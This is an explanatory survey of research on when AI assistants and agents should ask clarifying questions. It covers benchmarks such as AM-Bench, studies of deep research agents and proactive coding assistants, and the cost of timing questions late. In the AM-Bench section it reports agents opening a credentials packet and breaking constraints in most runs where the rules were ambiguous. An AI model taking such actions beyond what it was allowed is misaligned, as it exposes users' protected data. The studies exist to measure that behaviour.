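| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |

The scores are close together, and even a model that had seen the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.62. When correction was possible, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.2 to 3.6. With the tightest word limits, however, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

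On this small model, REVOIR had little advantage over ReAct when the answer ended the conversation. But with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it gave better answers than every version of ReAct. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on reducing uncertainty scored almost as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The experiment also tested whether a model asks better questions if it thinks for longer. GPT-5.4-mini has five reasoning settings. With ReAct at any setting above "low", it asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. All the models were small or fairly old, so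 the strongest current ones may behave differently.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned and then answered without asking a question, it often covered several readings in one reply. For example, it listed the actors from five versions of the Santa story. These answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalise length. For a question with a short factual answer, listing the possibilities may well be better than asking. It would work less well for Ruth's speech, where each possibility is another full draft to read.

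In the second experiment, an assistant in a simulated kitchen had to make breakfast for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the percentage of those preferences satisfied. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B, and the figures for the alternatives came from the benchmark's original study.

An assistant that never asked questions satisfied about 28% of preferences, and one that always asked satisfied 51 to 52% with about 22 questions. Reflection-DPO, a policy fine-tuned for the task, reached 43 to 44% with nearly ten questions. REVOIR reached 56 to 59% with about two, but it needed sample preference profiles from other users in its prompt. The 59% comes from tests in which the user's own profile was among the samples, so the 56% for new users is the better guide.

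Without any samples, REVOIR still scored about 50% when it tracked each preference separately. When its hypotheses were complete sets of preferences, it scored 33 to 36%, no better than ReAct. Much of its success in the kitchen therefore came from how it represented its guesses about the user, not just from its rule for comparing asking with acting.

### Simulated users and settled intents

Language models played the users in both experiments. To check the simulated user in the question-answering task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked a small group of people to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, including six that looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If real users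 miss mistakes like these, an assistant that relies on users to correct it will be corrected less often than REVOIR predicts.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a joke about the merger is worth 1 if the director is away and Ruth finds the merger funny, and 0 otherwise, while leaving it out is worth 0.8. If each condition independently has an even chance, a yes to either question alone raises the joke's value only to 0.5. The assistant would still leave it out, so neither question seems worth asking. Knowing both answers would be worth 0.05, because one time in four the assistant would include the joke and gain 0.2. Asking both questions in the same message would solve the problem here.

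When an assistant chooses a clarifying question, looking one step ahead may often be good enough. *Project Hermes* (2026), which proposes a way to check health predictions from wearable devices, chose questions one at a time and achieved 94% of the information gain of a method that looked three steps ahead, in one or two seconds instead of more than 30. The result came from synthetic data and measured only information gain, so it is a rough guide to how much value an assistant would lose by not looking further ahead.

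A bigger problem for half-formed work is that these models, like Horvitz's rule, treat what the user wants as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reward parameters as "static", and REVOIR's user has a fixed intent before sending the first message. REVOIR's scores held up well when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested users who sometimes replied "Just go with your best guess", but those users also had a particular reading in mind, and the grader marked the answer against it. REVOIR's calculation gives no credit for a reply that helps an undecided user choose between a toast and a tribute.

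## Whether assistants ask when a request leaves something out

Researchers were studying clarifying questions long before chat assistants existed. *DeepListener* (2000), by Horvitz and Tim Paek, used expected utility to guide clarification in systems that users spoke to. Later work looked at web search, where one ambiguous word can stand for several needs. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), by Mohammad Aliannejadi and colleagues, collected ambiguous queries, questions a search system could ask about them, and people's answers, and found that one well-chosen question could greatly improve the first result. A wrong guess is worse when the assistant is an agent, which carries out a task in many steps with tools, because it may work for a long time on the wrong job before the user sees anything.

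In most recent tests, researchers delete part of a complete request and check whether the assistant asks for it. They can grade the assistant because they know what they removed. But the imagined user already knows the answer to whatever the assistant should ask, so these tests provide little evidence about how assistants treat someone who can't yet decide whether Ruth's speech should be funny.

### How often agents ask

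*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, into seven versions each. One version is complete. Each of the other six has an ambiguous or missing goal, context (such as which data to use) or set of constraints (such as which files are off limits). For example, one complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gives only the file's location.

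The team ran five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model, connects it to tools and manages what it sees. With three attempts at each combination, this came to 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of the runs with complete requests. The results for the others were:

| What the request lacked | Agent asked | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% |
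| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Even with no goal, agents asked in fewer than a third of runs. The harness, the software around the model, made a large difference. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. But NullClaw didn't raise the rate for every model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in another harness, OpenClaw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked in about 11% in NullClaw and 19% in OpenClaw. It therefore makes little sense to call a model willing or unwilling to ask without naming the harness.

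The setup may have discouraged questions because nobody replied to them and one of the harnesses, Codex, ran in a non-interactive mode. Assistants may ask more often when a user is plainly present.

Agents that do research for a user ask even less. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. They first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who rewrote a query whenever the report wasn't what they wanted. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first had left out. The first query lacked some limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these cases. It lacked a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as how to compare the options, in 33%. The sample is small, and the figures cover only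 queries that had already failed, so they don't show how often researchers leave things out.

The team then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. The table shows how three agents responded when all three kinds were missing. Each range spans the results across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
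|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

These were the vaguest queries in the study. When only the scope was missing, the most common gap in the researchers' own queries, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. A language model sorted the responses by looking for signs of awareness in the agent's reasoning and answer, and it agreed closely with human readers on a sample of 192.

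### What a missing detail costs

Success fell from 76.5% to 12.5% when the goal was missing, but guessing accounts for only part of this fall. Agents that asked a sensible question and waited for a reply also failed, because no reply came. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request, which raised success with a missing goal to 36.6%. This estimate assumes that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would then do as well as if it had known from the start. Even with these assumptions, the success rate is less than half of 76.5%, mainly because most of the failed runs contained no question.

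An agent that leaves a task unfinished also hasn't necessarily held back. The team looked more closely at one model in one harness and found 112 runs with a missing goal in which the agent broke no rules but didn't finish the task. It had asked the user for information in only 55 of them.

When the context was ambiguous, agents tended to search rather than ask. They used 69% more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than with complete requests, but succeeded in only 27.8% of runs.

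The 0% for missing constraints should be read differently, because agents were scored on rules from the complete request, which they had never seen. They finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with complete requests. In one task, the agent has to find times for a customer meeting. The complete request forbids it to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints leaves out both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the packet is doing what the user said.

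This result therefore shows that a rule the user never mentions offers no protection, and that agents seldom ask whether there is one, but it can't show that agents ignore rules or even that they are careless. The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test of caution. In that version of the meeting task, the agent is still told not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions now present the packet as part of the final submission. Across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents kept to the rules in 46.6% of runs.

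For the research agents, Wen and colleagues graded each report against criteria written for the complete question. With all three kinds of information removed, scores fell by 60 to 65% on one benchmark and by 26 to 53% on the other two. Missing preferences usually mattered less than missing scope or terminology. Citations remained about as accurate, so a user could receive a well-supported report on the wrong subject. One complete question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

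Another question named a particular species of fungus, which the rewriting changed to "a fungus". The score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but here too the agents were graded on a detail they couldn't have known, so even a good general answer would have lost marks. The drop measures how much the answer depended on the missing detail rather than how well the agent handled the question it received.

Sometimes the missing information comes later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. One school arithmetic problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user reveals only later how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. The assistant can ask for these details or wait for the next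 message.

Laban and Hayashi found that scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task when the instruction was given piece by piece rather than all at once. Models given all the pieces together in a list scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording does not explain the drop. Models often attempted a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. They could still do the tasks on a good run, and their best scores fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

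This weakens the case for writing first and letting the user correct the result. The calculation for Ruth's speech assumed that a correction always leads to the right draft. But in a further test, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions and 59% when they arrived in pieces. When they arrived in pieces and the user then repeated everything in a final message, it scored only 77%. Its earlier attempts were still in the conversation and probably lowered the score. A wrong first draft of a long or complicated piece of work can therefore make the next draft worse.

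All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may recover better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) shows that training can change the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on the same kind of test after learning, among other things, to wait to answer while information was still arriving. In these tests, the user only adds information and never changes their mind.

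### Questions in everyday use

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models and with Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants tried to clarify something in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. People who played the assistant in a comparison set also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the assistants' low rate is not clear evidence of a failure to ask.

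The larger difference was in how often users had to correct the assistant, which they did in 18% of their turns with a language model and 3% with a human assistant. In 45% of turns, the language models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the humans. The tasks in the datasets weren't identical, which may explain some of the gap.

Users were also more likely to correct the assistant or rephrase their request if they had just done so. In one set of logs, the chance was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% immediately after another correction or rephrasing. An early misunderstanding may make later ones more likely, though difficult requests could produce the same pattern.

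Shaikh and colleagues used the logs to train a model that predicts from the user's message alone whether the user will soon have to correct or clarify something. Their example message is "Help me with this", almost exactly what the user typed below the notes for Ruth's speech, and the model predicts that a correction or clarification will follow. They then built a test from the messages with the clearest predictions. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly went ahead in 96% of cases where no question was needed, but asked a suitable question in only about 2% of cases that called for one.

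Some of those labels are debatable. The test expects a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be happy with a list of common causes. The predictions were also only moderately accurate overall. Still, a model that almost never asks will miss the clear cases too. Llama 3.1 8B was able to ask when told to. When the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever their predictor had flagged a message, it scored 54% on the whole test, more than twice the average of the unaided models.

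More recent figures from Anthropic show an agent asking more often. These figures come from 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

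These are shares of turns, so they can't be compared directly with AM-Bench's shares of whole runs. They also come from a product whose users are usually available to answer questions, and they don't measure how often Claude guessed when it should have asked. Users sometimes made up for a missing question by interrupting. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists missing technical context as the most common reason, at 32%, and Claude might have gotten some of that context earlier by asking.

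When Claude stopped on its own, its most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Gathering diagnostic information accounted for 21%, and clarifying a vague request for only 13%. Many of its questions therefore came at decision points, where the user may have needed to see the options before answering. Tests that delete a known fact from a finished request don't include this kind of question.

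### Which questions are worth asking

A question can fail because the answer wouldn't help or because the user can't give one. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied both problems in software repair. When the researchers removed some of the information from real bug reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

To find out which facts mattered, the team trained models to predict success from the kinds of information in each report. They then estimated each kind's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much a factor adds in different combinations with the others. Information about the error itself, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, had the strongest link with success, at 0.18. An error message can point to the faulty file, which saves the agent a long search. Details of how to make the repair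 scored 0.10, and a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.06. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is only suggestive.

A missing detail can be important even if people rarely leave it out. Software versions and settings were missing from only 3% of the vaguest reports, but seemed important in those cases. An assistant that asks about the details people usually omit may therefore miss the one blocking the work.

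To see which questions users could answer, Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked whether the missing information appeared in the original bug report. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do:

- "Share the stack trace" (the record of where the program crashed) was answerable, while "What is the middleware execution order?" was not.
- "Which Python version?" was answerable, while "What is the optimal version?" was not.
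- A request for a ten-line script that reproduced the problem worked better than a request to describe the whole system.

The differences were statistically significant but small. The original report also doesn't fully show what its writer knew or could find out. A programmer might be willing to run a test and paste in the result, but this method would count the question as unanswerable if the result wasn't in the report.

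The same approach works for the retirement speech. The assistant can ask how long the organiser gave the user to speak, which the user probably knows. It can also ask who will be in the room, which is easy to answer and could settle both the tone and how to handle the merger. Asking "What emotional arc do you want?" leaves the user to do the difficult part, though it sounds more thoughtful.

### Too many questions

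Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared several ways of asking on 250 incomplete bug reports, with another language model playing the user.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask useful questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of either model's questions were about information that was both missing and available. For an average report, GPT-5's user would therefore read about five questions and could give new information in response to two, while the trained model's user would read three and could do so for one.

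GPT-5 and the trained model asked different questions about a bug that put unwanted spaces into PDF files. GPT-5 asked the user for a small project and its intermediate typesetting code, and asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's stretchable spacing. The trained model asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. In another case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while the trained model asked none.

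Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, also measured the burden in turns. They gave eleven coding agents programming problems with missing or vague details and scripted the user's replies. On average, the agents took between 1.5 and 2.4 turns to obtain a missing detail. Li and colleagues argue that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. But their average excludes details that the agent never obtained, so an agent could look efficient by asking one easy question and giving up. The average therefore needs to be read alongside the number of missing details each agent recovered, which they report separately.

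The number of turns also doesn't fully measure how much an assistant's questions demand of the user. Five short questions in one message take one turn, but may be more tiring than two questions in separate messages. A single question can also require a lot of work. For example, GPT-5 nano asked one user to describe the full process for building a document, including the commands and any custom scripts. Neither Li and colleagues nor Vijayvargiya and colleagues used real people as the users, so we can't tell from their figures when questions become annoying.

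Shaikh and colleagues warn that questions can also draw out more than the user meant to share. If an assistant helping with a speech asks "Why are you unsure about the merger?", the user may describe a dispute with a director, when the speech only needed to avoid the subject. "Should I mention the merger?" would have needed only a yes or no.

### Stating an assumption and going ahead

If the assistant has a reasonable guess and the user can easily check it, the assistant can state its assumption instead of asking a question. The user can read "I've kept this to three minutes" in a few seconds and doesn't need to reply if it's right. This works best when the work is short or easy to change.

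In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, research agents' reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. This seems to count against stating assumptions, but the researchers suggest that agents may have done so mainly when the query was especially vague, which would explain the lower scores. The grading also gave no credit for the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that a user can see from the first paragraph that the report covers the wrong patients and stop reading.

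That benefit is smaller if the agent has already finished a long search. In the study of the three researchers, the agent couldn't take follow-up messages, so each correction meant submitting a new query and waiting for another report. If the assistant states its assumption before it starts, the user can correct the scope while that still takes little time. If it is going to wait for a reply anyway, it might as well ask a question.

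An assistant can sometimes cover the likely meanings of a request without choosing between them, as with the question about the Santa film. One research question about treating a mineral with sodium hydroxide was reworded to mention only "a base". DR Tulu discussed sodium hydroxide along with other bases, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. This is a single example, and the approach worked because the broader answer still covered sodium hydroxide.

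Telling the user about an assumption is a poor substitute for asking permission. If an agent opens a file of credentials and then reports that it assumed this was allowed, the user can object only after the credentials have been exposed.

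## When to wait

Even a well-chosen question can come at a bad moment. Suppose the user with the retirement speech is halfway through a sentence about the flood when the assistant asks whether they want a light toast or a formal tribute. By the end of the paragraph, the user might have written three jokes, which would answer the question. If not, the assistant could ask then without interrupting a sentence.

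The assistant can therefore compare the value of waiting with the value of asking. Suppose the right draft is still worth 1, and a question puts a burden of 0.3 on the user in mid-sentence and 0.1 at the end of the paragraph. Suppose also that there is an even chance the finished paragraph will show which kind of speech they want.

value of asking now = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

value of waiting, then asking only if still unsure = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95

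Waiting is better by 0.25, before counting any loss from the delay. In general:

gain from waiting = r × burden now + (1 − r) × (burden now − burden later) − loss from delay

Here, r is the chance that the user's next actions will make the question unnecessary. The loss from delay can be large. A user who writes four pages before the assistant asks how long the speech should be may have to throw most of them away.

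In a chat window, the user has stopped working to send the message, so r is usually close to 0 and a question is about as small a burden as it will ever be. Waiting matters more for assistants that can see work in progress, such as those in an editor, and for agents that can keep working on a task and ask later.

### How long LookOut waited

LookOut, the scheduling assistant, had to time its offer of the calendar whenever someone opened an email. An early offer distracted a person who was still reading, and a late one came after they had already opened the calendar by hand.

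To find a suitable delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they themselves asked for scheduling. The delay increased with message length along a roughly S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages, faster for medium ones, and then levelling off. It may level off because people stop reading once they have found the proposed time. The published curve comes from one user, with messages of up to about 2,500 characters and delays of up to about ten seconds. Horvitz suspected that unclear or complicated dates also affected the delay, and was still studying this.

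LookOut came with a default delay based on these studies. It could also learn a delay for each user from their behavior, or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. After asking a question, it waited longer for a reply if it calculated that the user probably wanted help, or if it detected a sound such as "hmmm".

Horvitz describes two ways to combine the delay with the rule for acting. The program can decide whether to offer help and then hold the offer until the user is probably ready, or it can use utilities that change over time. The second method is more complicated, but it lets the program drop an offer that has become useless, for example because the user has nearly finished making the appointment.

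The recordings show when people who wanted the calendar opened it. Horvitz gives no figures for how much more users liked offers made after the right delay. The method also requires knowing the message's length in advance. An assistant watching someone write a speech has no equivalent measure, so it has to look for breaks in the work instead.

### Stepping in while someone is programming

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises research suggesting that people find interruptions less disruptive when their mental workload is low or when they are between two parts of a task. Programmers spend considerable time recovering their train of thought after an interruption. Programming suits this research because software can detect many of its breaks, such as when a programmer runs the code or makes a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

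Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students program for 40 minutes in a web-based editor. Each student spent half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one of three assistants that also made suggestions unasked. Two of these waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. One of the two could also preview a change in the student's code. The third, the "persistent" version, cut the minimum time between rounds to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the others' instructions.

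Students passed about 12 to 18% more of the tests for their code with each of the three versions than with ordinary chat. But while 80 to 90% of students preferred the two calmer versions to ordinary chat, only 47% preferred the persistent one, which some called distracting or annoying. Students opened more suggestions from the persistent version than from the calmer version without a preview (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences were not statistically significant.

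Some of the improvement in test results may have come from access to the student's code, which the ordinary chat assistant lacked, rather than from stepping in unasked. Chen and colleagues also changed several features at once, so we can't attribute the persistent version's unpopularity only to how often it stepped in. Still, the students' preferences show that an assistant can raise a test score and also irritate the person using it.

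Pu and colleagues compared different moments for an AI to step in. They gave 18 computer science students three programming tasks of up to 30 minutes each. The AI replied only when prompted in one task, and also stepped in by itself in the other two. In one of those two, it had a visible cursor and a label such as "Thinking..." to show students what it was doing.

Students rated the version that only replied 1.6 out of 7 for disruption, the visible AI 3.8 and the invisible one 4.6. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students felt more efficient when the AI stepped in, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

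The AI stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptive. Students engaged most often after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). But responding to comments was risky because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and didn't want a response.

Finishing a block of code is also a natural break, but students ignored about half of the messages the assistant sent then. In many of them, the assistant only acknowledged that the block was complete and asked whether the student needed anything else, so good timing could do little to make them useful.

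Pu and colleagues report that writing new code was the stage with the most disruptions (33%), but it also accounted for 38% of interactions, so an interaction then was no more likely than average to be disruptive. Interactions during debugging were disruptive far less often, making up 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. A student whose program has just failed has usually stopped writing, and the error gives the assistant something specific to discuss.

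### Five days with professional developers

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers doing their normal jobs. The developers used an assistant that offered to improve their code inside Fleet, an editor made by JetBrains, where both lead authors work. The assistant made 229 offers. The usage data came from 18 machines, only eight of which were still active on the fifth day.

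Developers engaged with 52% of the 155 offers made after a commit. They engaged with 46% of the 35 offers made after they had given the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, and dismissed 23%. They engaged with 31% of the 39 offers made when they had just declined an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One developer said the offers after a declined edit felt like advertising.

When a developer declines an edit, the assistant learns that its guess was poor, but it should probably wait rather than ask what went wrong. The developer may already know what to do next. In the formula, r is high because the next line they type will probably reveal more than their answer to a question would, and they won't have to stop working to provide it.

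Timing may not explain the whole difference. The assistant offered to review finished changes after a commit, but offered an explanation or another attempt after a declined edit. People might prefer reviews at any time. A few busy developers could also have strongly affected the percentages.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion in chats that the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the difference may also arise because people save their harder questions for chats they start, and because they could skip any offer that didn't look useful. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, so engaging with an offer doesn't mean that it helped.

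A dismissal is ambiguous too. In earlier sessions with seven developers, Kuo and colleagues found that people often rejected a suggestion because they were moving to another task, not because they disliked it. An assistant that learns from dismissals could therefore conclude that its advice was bad when only the timing was wrong.

### What a pause reveals

A user who pauses may be thinking, though many assistants treat the pause as a chance to help. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the AI could offer help once a student had done nothing in the editor for 30 seconds. The aim was to offer help when the student's mental workload was low, but at these times it was often high. Students said they were usually thinking through a design or a problem, and preferred to ask for help only if they couldn't solve it themselves.

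Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested AI help that arrives after a pause. They had 66 people solve puzzles by sliding blocks to free a car. Each person started a puzzle with $3, lost one cent per second and paid five cents for every move the AI made. A third could request moves with a button. Another third chose, before each puzzle, how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. The rest had no help.

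All three groups made similar progress. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7, while people with the button rated it 4.1. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got.

People with the button usually paused before they pressed it. The typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the same person's other pauses in that puzzle. This shows that people who want help tend to have paused first, but it doesn't show how often a long pause means that someone wants help. If someone pauses for a long time 50 times and wants help after five of those pauses, an assistant that responds to every one will be wrong nine times out of ten. Each second also counted against the players, so they had a reason not to sit and think, unlike someone writing a speech.

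One advantage of the timer was that users set it themselves, since people differ in what they want. Among the players without help, ten of the twelve who planned their moves said they would rather ask for help, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help that came after failed attempts.

What a user does can be a better guide to when an assistant should step in than how long they pause. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) describes WebSeek, a browser extension that helps people collect information from web pages in tables. For example, after the user has filled in two cells of a new column, WebSeek can suggest the rest in pale text, which the user accepts with one key. The two filled cells indicate what belongs in the column, so WebSeek doesn't have to ask.

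Fifteen people tried WebSeek on two tasks. In 83% of sessions, they used suggestions that appeared directly in their work. Most people deliberately paused to let these suggestions appear, and one preferred to do some steps first so that the system could infer what they wanted. People used side-panel suggestions, which often proposed larger steps such as making a chart, in only 14% of sessions. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether an assistant that simply asked would have done as well.

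Conversations also have breaks. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that suggests starting a separate branch when the topic drifts, or returning to the main discussion when a side question seems settled. The prototype changes nothing until the user agrees.

### When an agent is already working

An agent can also postpone a question, but it usually keeps working in the meantime. If that work rests on a guess, the loss from delay grows with every step that the guess affects. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses this as an upper limit:

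value of an answer at time t ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − C(t))

The agent's commitment, C(t), is the share of the work that already depends on the missing information. An answer that would have been worth 0.4 at the start is worth at most 0.2 once half the work is committed.

The formal definition counts only the actions taken so far, but the limit makes sense only if C is a share of the whole task. Otherwise, one wrong first step would make every later answer worthless. The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of an email it has sent but not of a paragraph it can rewrite.

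The PricewaterhouseCoopers team that built the model expected a missing goal to cause problems quickly, since a goal shapes almost everything the agent does. They expected not knowing where some data is located to cause problems more gradually, because it affects fewer steps and the agent may find the data by searching.

To test this, the team removed information from tasks in three benchmarks to create 84 incomplete requests. The agent couldn't ask questions, but it received the missing information in a message that typically began "By the way". The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the complete request. In other runs, the message never arrived. Each model had three attempts under each condition, and the team counted a success if at least one attempt worked. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs.

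The table shows the share of successes for selected conditions. A case is one incomplete request given to one model.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input data | 28 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
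| SWE-Bench Pro, constraints | 31 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input data | 24 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents given the complete request, which scored 0.80. By 70%, learning the goal made no difference. One request asked for data in a format suited to spreadsheets. The user wanted a simple table in CSV, but the models chose JSON, a format mainly used by programs. When they learned this halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

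On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, late answers were better than no answer for all four kinds of information. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that any kind of answer given after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. When constraints were missing, agents succeeded in 74% of cases if they learned them 70% of the way through the task, 68% if they learned them at 90%, and 56% if they never did. Late answers may have helped because code is fairly easy to rewrite. Some of these repairs also needed only one action, so the "early" and "late" messages arrived at the same point, which made timing look less important than it is.

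The samples are all small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.39 on MCP-Atlas is the difference between 14 and seven cases out of 18. The apparent harm from learning about input data at 90% of the task amounts to about two cases. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents with a complete goal succeeded in only 20% of cases, too few to learn much from about timing. Late answers still had a drawback there, because by 90% of the task, 22% of the agents' actions were ones they didn't take when they had the complete request.

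The models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at abandoning a wrong start. In separate sessions where the models could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first one 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, when they asked at all. The team considers this too late for questions about goals. But those sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal earlier had made no measurable difference, so they don't show that asking sooner would have helped.

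### Silence, a question now or a question later

Silence is best while the user is still working and nothing the assistant is doing depends on a guess. Someone in the middle of the flood story gives more evidence of its tone with every line, and may still be deciding what the tone should be. If the assistant asks about tone before the story is finished, the user might say "not sure", but they might have a clear answer afterwards. Waiting can therefore improve the answer and make it easier to give.

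The assistant should ask a question right away if the answer will shape most of the work, or if its next step would be hard to reverse. Suppose the user asks an agent to make a slideshow for Ruth's party and send it to the guests. Whether the slideshow should be funny or solemn affects almost every slide, so the agent should ask before it starts. The user has just sent the request, so this is a convenient time for them to answer.

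A question can wait if the agent has useful work to do that doesn't depend on the answer, or may find the answer along the way. It could collect the photographs and sort them by year before asking whether to include any from the merger. By then, it might have found that there aren't any. If there are, it can ask about the merger and the guest list together before it chooses the slides.

But this works only if the user will be there to reply. If they plan to leave the agent running overnight, a question that would have taken ten seconds to answer in the evening could hold up the work until morning. Before they leave, the agent should ask about anything important it can foresee, even if some of the questions turn out to be unnecessary.

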